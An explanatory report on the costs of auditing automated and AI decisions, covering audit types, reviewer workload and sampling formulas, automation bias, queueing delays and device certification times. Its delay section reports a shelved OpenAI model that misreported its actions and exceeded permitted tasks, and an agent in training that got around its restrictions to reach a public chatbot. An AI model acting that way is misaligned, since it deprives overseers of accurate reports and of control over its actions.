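# The costs of auditing AI decisions: delay, auditor workload and the growth of oversight institutions

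## What auditing an AI decision involves and what it costs

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide matters about people, or to propose decisions that an official then approves. Benefit offices use it to assess eligibility, banks to approve credit and employers to sift job applications. Some of this software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Much of the newer software is artificial intelligence (AI), which derives its rules from past data. Both kinds make mistakes, which can leave someone without an income, a loan or a job interview. Several governments now require organisations to check such systems, and some organisations check them voluntarily.

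People use the word "auditing" for several kinds of checks, which differ greatly in who does them, when, and on how many decisions. In a *system audit*, auditors periodically examine an AI system as a whole: its data, design, error rates and effects on different groups. In a *case review*, a person checks one decision that an AI system has made or proposed, either before it takes effect or later, when somebody appeals. Regulators also inspect systems under their legal powers, usually because they suspect a problem.

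### System audits

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four UK regulators, sorts system audits by depth. In a governance audit, the auditor reads policies and documentation to check whether the organisation followed the right procedures. In an empirical audit, the auditor feeds the system test inputs or collects its real outputs, then measures, for example, whether a face-recognition system errs more often on some groups of faces. This can show that something is wrong but generally not why. In a technical audit, the auditor examines the training data, the source code and how the developers built the model. The regulators warn that a deep technical audit can take a lot of time and staff. They think it may suit medical screening but is unnecessary in most other contexts.

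The auditor may work for the organisation being audited or come from outside it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders trust internal audits less, partly because organisations rarely share the results. External auditors include audit firms, researchers and public agencies. For certain high-risk products in the European Union, they also include notified bodies, which are independent organisations that member states designate to check whether products meet EU requirements.

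An external audit mostly consists of collecting and testing evidence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out a procedure modelled on financial auditing. The auditor first learns what the system does and how the organisation uses it. The organisation then submits documents to show that it meets a list of criteria, and the auditor verifies them, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report and certifies whether the system passed. Auditors can run the tests themselves or examine tests that the organisation has already run. Examining existing tests saves work where the organisation has a competent internal team, but there is some risk that the auditor will approve the team's work without scrutinising it.

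New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of this type for automated hiring tools. An independent auditor must at least assess whether the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups at different rates. The audit can reveal a disparity across thousands of applications, but not whether the employer should have interviewed a particular rejected applicant.

Auditors can do this work before or after a system launches, and Canada's federal government wants it done before. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, each department scores its system from level I (little impact on people) to level IV (very high impact). From level II upwards, the department must have qualified experts review the system and publish the review or a summary before the system goes live. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision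 Systems* suggests allowing, for example, one to three months for the review, and calls for at least one expert at levels II and III and at least two at level IV.

Audit results also go out of date. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum points out that audits generally describe a system at one point in time, while some developers retrain their models weekly or even daily. After retraining, the error rates found in the audit may no longer hold, so an organisation that wants continuing assurance has to pay for another audit.

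### Case reviews before a decision and on appeal

A case reviewer is typically someone who could have made the decision without the software, such as a caseworker, recruiter or doctor. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, treats human oversight as most consequential just before an output takes effect, because a person can still prevent the harm.

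How many decisions get this treatment depends on rules and choice. At levels III and IV of the Canadian scale, a human must make the final decision in every case. An agency can also review selectively. The EDPS describes a welfare system that would pass a claim to a human operator when, for example, income records conflict with the income the claimant declared.

In the UK, the number of decisions a person must review depends on whether the law treats them as wholly automated. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, organisations have had more freedom since 5 February 2026 to make wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, if they put safeguards in place. Under *What are the ADM safeguards?*, draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, organisations must tell people about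 the decision, let them make representations, offer human intervention and let them contest the outcome. These requirements don't apply if a person takes a meaningful part in each decision. In the hiring example in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiter goes through all the scores and profiles, can consult the CVs, and then decides on each candidate. The ICO wants every candidate to get this attention, including those with low scores, but concedes that employers use these tools to reduce human labour.

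An employer therefore has roughly two options: pay for a review of every candidate, or automate fully and pay for reviews when candidates object. The second looks much cheaper, and the first does not free the employer from all other duties. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review by LOTI, a London local-government technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that many decisions outside these provisions still carry review and transparency obligations under other rules. It also says reviews should be timely, meaningful and competent, so the cheapest kind of review, clicking "approve", is not enough.

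Review on appeal happens after the decision has taken effect. A caseworker, a senior official or a tribunal re-examines one case because the person concerned has complained. The number of reviews depends on how many people know they can object and think it worth the trouble. Appeals are poor at catching some errors. For example, a claimant who receives too much money has little reason to appeal.

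Reviewers can miss errors even when they check a decision. The EDPS cites an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell markedly, even among the experienced ones. Researchers call this tendency to defer to the machine automation bias. The cost of a review therefore doesn't measure its value, because an agency pays for the reviewer's half hour whether or not the reviewer spots the mistake.

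Paying for case reviews does not excuse an organisation from auditing the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive still applies where an officer takes the final decision. A Canadian department with a high-impact system therefore pays for both the expert review and the officers.

### Inspections by regulators

A regulator's inspection may use any of these methods, but it has more legal force and happens more rarely. According to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, UK regulators can demand data and code, compel people to attend interviews and, in some cases, visit premises. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel comparison site, and found that they weighted the ranking towards hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions. This weighting shaped an enormous number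 of search results, which the inspectors did not need to check one by one.

Few organisations will ever be inspected. Experts whom the four regulators consulted doubted that regulators could investigate every alleged harm. Less formal contact also reaches few organisations. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its study of automated hiring. Even without formal inspections, these conversations led the ICO to conclude that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

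### Kinds of cost and who bears them

All four activities use skilled people's hours, which are the easiest cost to see. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the manual EU officials follow when estimating the effects of a proposed law, classifies costs more broadly. It separates direct costs, which follow from the legal rule itself, from indirect costs, which arise in related markets or fall on people the rule does not target. The table adapts that scheme to auditing AI decisions.

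| Cost | Who bears it first | Does it grow with the number of decisions? | One-off or recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' hours in a system audit | The audited organisation, or the public body that does the audit | Hardly | Recurring, once per audit |
| Reviewers' hours in case reviews | The organisation that runs the AI system | Yes, with every reviewed case | Recurring |
| Delay | People waiting for a decision; organisations waiting to launch a system | Yes for held-up cases, no for a held-up launch | Either |
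| Other compliance costs (legal advice, record-keeping, staff training) | The organisation under the legal duty | Only in part | Both |
| Upkeep of public bodies | Taxpayers, or regulated firms through fees | Only in part, through complaints and appeals | Set-up once, then recurring |
| Indirect costs, such as the loss of a useful tool | Customers, applicants, suppliers | No fixed relation | Either |

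*Compliance cost* is what an organisation spends to meet a legal duty, including a duty to undergo an audit. The spending starts before the audit, because someone has to read the rules and work out what they require. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies its draft guidance on automated decisions, lists these familiarisation costs per organisation. Officials who estimate compliance costs try to count only the incremental cost, which is the spending that the new rule causes.

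The rows of the table overlap, so simply adding them up would count some money twice. When an employer in New York hires an auditor, for example, the invoice covers the auditor's hours and is also a compliance cost for the employer. Fees can be double counted too. If a regulator charges firms for its inspections, the fee transfers money from the firms to the regulator, and the cost to society is the inspectors' work. The European Commission warns against such double counting, and also notes that an organisation that pays a charge may pass it on to its customers.

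Rule changes can also shift costs from one party to another. If a government drops a reporting duty, firms save the hours they spent on reports, but the authority may have to send out more inspectors to gather the same information.

Delay gets little attention in official estimates. The European Commission classes unnecessary waiting as a "hassle cost", and admits that most of its assessments leave this category out because it is poorly defined. An extra month's wait for a benefits claimant may be the most serious burden of an audit, but no organisation's accounts will record it.

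Indirect costs are even harder to measure. An agency may drop a tool because the audits cost more than the tool saves, or because its managers fear what an audit will find. If the tool worked, the public loses faster or more accurate decisions, and that loss doesn't appear in any accounts. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How to measure the impacts of regulation on business* (2021), from the UK body that scrutinises the government's cost estimates, notes that very few countries try to measure effects that depend on how businesses react.

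Even when a tool is known to have been withdrawn, the effect of withdrawing it can be impossible to assess. *When is a decision automated?* describes how the UK Home Office pledged in August 2020 to stop using a tool that sorted visa applications, before a court could hear a legal challenge to it. The ministry had defended the tool by saying that it allocated applications but did not decide them. It is difficult for outsiders to judge whether the public lost something useful or got rid of something harmful, because the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

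The table makes two distinctions that are easy to confuse. A fixed cost stays about the same however many decisions the system makes, while a per-case cost rises with each one. Either kind can recur or occur only once. For example, a yearly system audit is a recurring fixed cost, while rechecking last year's refusals after an agency discovers a fault is a one-off, per-case cost.

The difference between fixed and per-case costs matters most when a system grows. If two agencies use the same eligibility software, one for a thousand decisions a year and the other for a million, a yearly system audit costs them nearly the same. Canadian guidance supports this. The Government of Canada lists what determines how long an expert review takes, and the list includes the system's complexity, its impact level, the number of reviewers and their security clearance, but not the number of decisions. The cost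 of case reviews, by contrast, grows with every decision that a person has to read. Frequent retraining can also raise the cost of system audits, but that increase depends on the number of software versions.

### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency makes these costs easier to compare. Its AI system makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 5% are wrong. Each case review takes half an hour and costs the agency $30. Reviewers correct 80% of the wrong decisions they see (the *detection rate*). For simplicity, the example assumes that they never reverse a correct decision. Each uncorrected error costs $400, whether the loss falls on a claimant who goes without money or on the taxpayers who fund an overpayment.

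The errors are unevenly spread. If the agency ranks its cases by risk, the riskiest tenth holds 40% of all the errors.

These illustrative numbers do not describe any real agency, and actual error rates, review times and losses vary widely between programmes. They are round to make the sums easy to follow, and they are enough to work out how many reviewers the agency would need and whether the reviews would be worth their cost.

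## How much work auditors have to do

A 40-hour week adds up to 2,080 paid hours a year, but holidays, sickness, training and meetings take up many of them. The invented benefits agency gets perhaps 1,500 productive hours a year from each reviewer. At half an hour per case, reviewing all 100,000 AI decisions takes 50,000 hours, or about 33 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth takes 5,000 hours, or about 3.3 reviewers.

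The general formula is:

reviewers = decisions per year × share reviewed × hours per review ÷ productive hours per reviewer

The hours per review are probably the easiest figure to underestimate, because one missing payslip can mean a phone call and a second look at the file. If reviews took an hour on average, the agency would need 67 people to check everything. The formula also leaves out managers and trainers and treats claims as arriving evenly through the year. When they arrive in bursts, the agency needs spare staff or builds up a backlog.

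A small team that reads only the riskiest cases corrects many more errors per hour than a team that reads every case. Of the 5,000 wrong decisions a year, 2,000 are in the riskiest tenth of cases, where one decision in five is wrong. With a detection rate of 80%, the 3.3 reviewers correct 1,600 errors, or one for about every three hours of work. In the other 90,000 cases, only one decision in 30 is wrong. Reading those as well would take another 30 reviewers, who would work nearly 19 hours for each error they corrected.

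### How many cases an auditor must sample

An auditor who only wants to know how often the system errs can read a random sample. The standard formula for its size is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the error rate the auditor expects and d is the margin of error. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if auditors drew many such samples, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. To estimate a 5% error rate to within one percentage point, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825 cases. Reading them would take one reviewer about 900 hours, well under a year's work. Halving the margin to half a percentage point quadruples the sample to about 7,300.

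The formula does not include the number of decisions the agency makes. For an agency that makes 100,000 decisions, the correction for small populations only lowers the sample from 1,825 to about 1,790. An agency that makes a million decisions needs practically the same sample, which is one reason a system audit takes hardly any more work for a larger system.

These figures assume that auditors recognise every wrong decision they read. If they catch only 80% of the errors, a true error rate of 5% will look like 4%, with a range of roughly 3.1% to 4.9%. That range excludes the true rate, and a larger sample would only narrow it around 4%. Audit samples therefore need more careful reading than routine reviews, perhaps by two people independently, and half an hour per case is too little.

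Comparing two groups takes more cases than estimating one rate. Suppose the auditor suspects that the system errs in 5% of cases in one group and 7% in another. The number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This comes to about 2,200 cases per group. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, a probability called the audit's *power*.

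Error rates are harder to compare when a group is small. If a group makes up a tenth of claimants, a simple random sample would need 22,000 cases to include 2,200 of its members, so the auditor does better to sample each group separately. If the group files only 1,500 claims a year, a year's claims are too few, whatever the agency is willing to spend. The hiring audits that New York requires avoid most of this labour because they compare selection rates, which a computer can calculate from the employer's records, whereas comparing error rates requires someone to work out what the right decision would have been in each case.

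Auditors need the largest samples when checking for rare and serious faults. For example, a system might occasionally stop a pension because it has confused the claimant with a dead person of the same name. If the fault occurs at a rate q, the chance that a sample of n cases contains no instance of it is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ q. To show with 95% confidence that the fault is rarer than 1 in 10,000, the auditor therefore needs about 30,000 cases with no instance of it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, applies this rule to any claim that a kind of AI output needs no review, with q set at the error rate below which skipping the review would be acceptable.

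One failure in the sample raises the number of cases the auditor must review from 30,000 to about 47,000. If reviewers overlook one fault in five, the auditor needs 37,500 cases even if they find no faults.

Rarer errors need larger samples because the auditor learns about the error rate mostly from the errors in the sample. At a 5% error rate, 1,825 cases contain about 91 errors. At 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, the same sample would most likely contain none, so the auditor couldn't tell the two rates apart. A margin of one percentage point is also too wide to be useful when the rate is a hundredth of a point. For a 5% rate, that margin is a fifth of the true value. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within a fifth of its value would take about 960,000 cases, more than nine years of the agency's decisions.

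| Task | Cases to read | Hours at 30 minutes each | Reviewers for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every decision | 100,000 | 50,000 | 33.3 |
| Review the riskiest tenth | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3.3 |
| Estimate a 5% error rate to within one point | 1,825 | 913 | 0.6 |
| Tell 5% from 7% between two groups | 4,400 | 2,200 | 1.5 |
| Show that a fault is rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 10 |

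### What happens when reviewers run out of time

An agency that cannot afford 33 reviewers can still claim to review every decision with ten, but they would have only 15,000 hours, or nine minutes per decision. In the best-known case, from American health insurance, reviews were much shorter still.

In 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to process claims. It let Cigna's doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At half an hour each, the same denials would have taken 150,000 hours. The doctors signed off denials in bulk, so the average doesn't describe how they read a typical case.

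Cigna replied that it had built the system to approve certain routine claims faster, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a US doctors' campaign group. The article also describes time targets for Cigna's other reviews. Internal dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the insurer's advance approval of an expensive procedure or medicine. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they could not do a good job in that time.

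Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in a federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they argue Cigna broke state insurance rules, which they say require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding. Much seems to depend on whether a doctor's signature on a batch of denials counts as a review. It is unclear whether a court has ruled on the lawfulness of the reviews.

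Appeals put little pressure on insurers to review claims more carefully, because customers appeal so few denials that a hasty one creates little later work for the company. PBS cites federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller picture of reviewers with heavy workloads. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output per engineer with the help of AI. The unit of output was the pull request, a proposed change to the company's code that a colleague normally checks before the author merges it into the shared version.

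By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the level of early 2025. Adopting and using AI tools accounted for only part of this increase, a gain of 1.46 times by the study's main estimate. The total volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer faced about twice as many.

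The company coped partly by doing more human reviews, but mostly by moving review to AI tools. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

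Reviewers as a group did more careful work than before, even though commented reviews fell from 39% to 21% of the total. Because the volume had tripled, the number of commented reviews rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Reviewers still could not keep up with the code, and AI reviews filled most of the gap.

It is harder to tell whether the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. They found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But a high merge rate means little when the people who approve merges have become more lenient, and the share of undone changes doesn't reflect unnoticed bugs or code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers didn't measure what share of faulty changes reviewers caught before or after.

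The study therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion. When output outgrows the supply of reviewers, human review may cover less of that output and go less deep, and the organisation's usual statistics may not show it. The study doesn't show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary. A benefits agency should be especially careful not to assume so, because people often notice faulty code when a program crashes, whereas a wrongly refused claimant may just go away. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and much new code.

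### Missing errors because they are rare

Reviewers who have enough time can still miss errors, and they seem to miss a larger share of them when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2005 laboratory study, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed the target 7% of the time when it was in half of the images and 30% of the time when it was in 1% of them.

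According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, other researchers have found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, not just volunteers. One explanation is inattention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

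Most attempts to fix the problem have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried several methods, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only method that helped was mixing in short bursts of trials with many targets, followed by feedback on how people had done. It also made them report more targets that weren't there. In a benefits agency, the equivalent would be reviewers reversing more correct decisions.

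It is unclear whether the effect carries over to people who check AI advice. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same man, with a suggestion from an AI system. The photographs showed different men in 50%, 10% or 5% of pairs, depending on the condition, and this made no significant difference to accuracy. But the test was weak, because each condition had only 40 pairs, so the 5% condition had only two mismatches. Participants were more inclined to answer "same man" when mismatches were rare.

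A claimant's file also differs from an X-ray image because a caseworker can go through it with a checklist. But even if reviewers stay fully alert, each correction takes more work as errors become rarer. Suppose the agency's AI improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong. Reviewing every decision still takes 50,000 hours but now corrects 800 errors instead of 4,000, so each correction takes more than 62 hours. If the detection rate also fell from 80% to 70%, each correction would take about 71 hours.

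*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, argues that better software can make checking more expensive per error found. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who find that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as an AI system becomes more accurate. The paper adds that total work and harm can rise even as software improves. If AI tools help people file three times as many applications while better screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

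### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is a separate problem that also appears when errors are common. In the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, the supposed AI system was wrong about 12 of the last 40 images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and real systems may err less often or less plausibly.

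Training doesn't reliably stop people from following bad AI advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for those who received sound advice. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so extreme haste like that at Cigna can't explain the result.

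Other medical experts were harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimates across an important threshold only 67 times. They corrected their own errors in 29 of these cases and abandoned correct judgements in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned correct judgements, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. An employer who tracked only how often reviewers gave in to bad advice would have missed this effect.

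The share of errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of the mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Benefit decisions often depend on such rules. If the agency's reviewers detected 31% of errors instead of 80%, they would correct 1,550 wrong decisions in their 50,000 hours instead of 4,000. Trained caseworkers should do better than online workers with a short tutorial, but the agency would have to test whether they do.

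Beck and colleagues also asked some participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra step made people reject fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, and overall accuracy hardly changed. An agency that requires written reasons for overruling the AI, but not for agreeing with it, may be creating the same incentive. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect, though it was only £0.75.

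Redesigning what reviewers see can save time without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and became more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An agency might still find such an interface useful for saving time, as long as the agency doesn't take reviewers' confidence as evidence of accuracy.

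Some of the research probably exaggerates the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts doing something close to their real jobs. However, the Pakistani doctors were also experts doing a task close to their own, although their patients were fictitious. The size of the bias probably depends heavily on the people and the task, so an agency can't take its detection rate from somebody else's experiment.

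### Whether required oversight can make things worse

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to check the decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) criticizes this response, citing evidence that people are bad at such checks. If they can't reliably catch the algorithm's errors, the requirement makes a faulty system look safe without making it safe, so an agency can introduce a system it would otherwise have struggled to defend. When the system then harms somebody, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who approved the decision.

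Heavy workloads strengthen the argument. In comments on Google's Gmail, quoted in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green said that the people overseeing the software have many cases to review on a tight schedule. UK law also gives organisations a reason to present even a hurried reviewer's involvement as meaningful, because its safeguards for wholly automated decisions no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved.

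One reply is that people and algorithms sometimes do well together. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which randomly chosen child-protection workers had access to an algorithm while they decided which reports to investigate. Child injuries fell by 29%, and the workers paid closer attention to other information that the algorithm had highlighted. This is strong evidence that experienced staff can use such a tool well. However, the experiment compared workers with and without the algorithm. Green's claim is about whether people catch the algorithm's mistakes, and testing it would require comparing workers who use the algorithm against the algorithm acting alone.

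Another reply is that reviewers fail because agencies give them too little support. Digital Government Hub's *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in public benefits, recommends adequate resources, clear interfaces, ways for staff to report problems, and human involvement from the design stage onwards. This advice is sensible, but it supports part of Green's point, because a rule that merely requires a human reviewer guarantees none of these things. It is also expensive to follow, because an agency needs its 33 reviewers and must give them time to do more than read cases.

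Weak oversight is also not enough reason for agencies to drop it. Even reviewers who catch only 31% of errors would correct 1,550 decisions a year in the invented agency, which matters to those claimants. The harm Green describes arises when the agency uses those reviewers to justify adopting a system it should have rejected.

Green's proposal would shift some of the work from daily case reviews to the period before launch, rather than simply remove the reviewers. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The justification would then need public review and democratic approval.

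Measuring how often reviewers catch wrong decisions need not take many hours. To estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, an agency needs to see how reviewers handle roughly 250 wrong decisions. If 5% of decisions are wrong, expert checkers have to go through about 5,000 ordinary cases to find that many. If the agency instead plants 250 known errors among the ordinary cases, reading them takes its reviewers about 125 hours, and preparing them takes additional time. However, reviewers may catch planted errors more easily than real ones, according to work by Kumar and colleagues cited in *Counting the Bandages*.

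## How auditing delays decisions

The *delay* that auditing causes is the extra time a decision or product takes to come into effect because somebody must check it. In the invented benefits agency, a case review takes half an hour, but the claimant may wait much longer because the file has to reach a reviewer first.

When an agency holds a case for review, the claimant waits until the reviewer finishes. A company that needs outside approval to sell a product must wait for it, and so must the customers who would have used the product. Government departments also wait when they need an expert review before launching a system. Someone who appeals against a decision already in force has to live with it until the appeal is decided. Waiting for approval delays every decision the system would have made, rather than one at a time as a case review does.

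### Time spent checking and time spent on repairs

An audit causes some delay even when the product or decision has no faults, because the auditor still has to examine it. If the auditor finds a fault, the delay grows while somebody repairs it and the auditor checks again. Usually only the time spent checking should be attributed to the audit, because without one the organisation would probably have to repair the fault anyway, after it had hurt someone.

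A recent case at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate the two. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not publicly identify.

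OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That was seven weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had promised the earlier model for October, so customers got their update about two and a half to seven weeks late.

Most of this delay seems to come from the model's faults. OpenAI had presumably allowed for testing when it planned an October release, so a model that passed would have come out on time. But a separate incident may have added to the delay. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent OpenAI was training offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models until it had taken further precautions. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but if repairing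 Astra required more training, the pause would have delayed the repair too. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training only shortly before the November release, after cutting off the models' internet access.

The weeks may also not have been well spent. If a test raises a false alarm, or a developer sets the standard too high, the audit delays the release unnecessarily. Jain acknowledged a trade-off, and Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent at difficult tasks and keeping it from unauthorised actions. Outsiders can't judge what the standard should have been without knowing which evaluations the model did badly in. Bloomberg's account of GPT-6.2 covers its skill with spreadsheets and performance on professional work, but gives no new results for those two evaluations.

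A late audit can also make a repair slower. If a department learns of a fault in its training data a week before launch, it may have to rebuild a system that it could have corrected with little work a year earlier. The fault would have needed repair anyway, so the audit's timing accounts for only some of the delay.

### Why waits grow suddenly

The invented agency sends the riskiest tenth of its decisions to reviewers. This comes to 10,000 cases a year, or an average of 40 per day over 250 working days. Its 3.3 reviewers can finish exactly 40 cases a day, so they have no spare capacity to catch up after a busy week.

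Suppose the agency hires slightly more staff, about 3.7 reviewers, who can finish 44 cases a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is:

mean time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

With capacity and arrivals in cases per day, the answer comes out in days.

| Cases arriving per day | Share of capacity used | Mean time per case | Average number of cases on hand |
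|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 91% | a quarter of a day | 10 |
| 43 | 98% | 1 day | 43 |
| 43.9 | 99.8% | 10 days | 439 |
| 50 | 114% | keeps growing | 1,500 after 250 days |

Going from 40 cases a day to 43 adds less than 8% to the work but makes the wait four times as long, because reviewers can't use the spare hours from a quiet Monday when too many cases arrive on Thursday. They have to fit Thursday's surplus into the spare time on the following days. At 40 cases a day, the team has time for four extra cases daily and clears a surplus of 40 in ten days. At 43, it has time for only one extra case and needs 40 days, during which another surplus will probably arrive.

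Once arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog grows every day. If 50 cases arrive each day and the team can review 44, the backlog reaches 1,500 after a year of 250 working days. A claimant who joins the end of that backlog waits about 34 working days, or nearly seven weeks. Even if arrivals then drop back to 40 a day, the team can reduce the backlog by only four cases a day and needs another 375 working days to clear it. A temporary shortage of reviewers can therefore delay claimants long after it ends.

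The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. It treats the team as a single desk that takes cases in order of arrival. Review times vary randomly around their average, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and nobody withdraws a claim. (The mathematical name for this model is the M/M/1 queue.)

Real agencies break most of these assumptions. If every review took exactly half an hour, the time spent waiting before a review would halve. Bursts of claims, for example after a factory closes, make waits longer. Letting urgent cases jump the queue shortens their wait but lengthens everyone else's. The results are also long-run averages, which take a very long time to reach when an agency is near full capacity. An agency that starts with no backlog and receives 43.9 cases a day would have waits of roughly two to three days at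 the end of the first year, and would take decades to settle at the long-run average of ten days.

The formula also assumes that reviewers' pace and care stay constant. But they may hurry when files pile up, as the software reviewers in the study by He and colleagues may have done. The agency's waiting times would then look fine even though its reviewers were missing more errors.

### How long product certification takes

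The best figures on approval times come from medical devices. In the EU, manufacturers generally need a certificate from a notified body before they can sell any device riskier than the simplest ones, including most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. The manufacturer shows that its product meets the requirements through a procedure called *conformity assessment*.

The European Commission pays for regular surveys of the notified bodies that certify medical devices. The latest results, in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), cover all 52 bodies up to the end of February 2026. Manufacturers need a certificate for their quality management system, meaning the procedures they use to design and make devices, and for some riskier products they also need one for the product. Of the bodies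 that had issued both, 51% said the two together usually take 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract with the manufacturer, and another 31% said 19 to 24 months. The survey does not report software separately, so AI products may take more or less time.

Manufacturers report longer waits than notified bodies do. The Austrian National Public Health Institute surveyed both groups, and the table shows their answers for October 2025.

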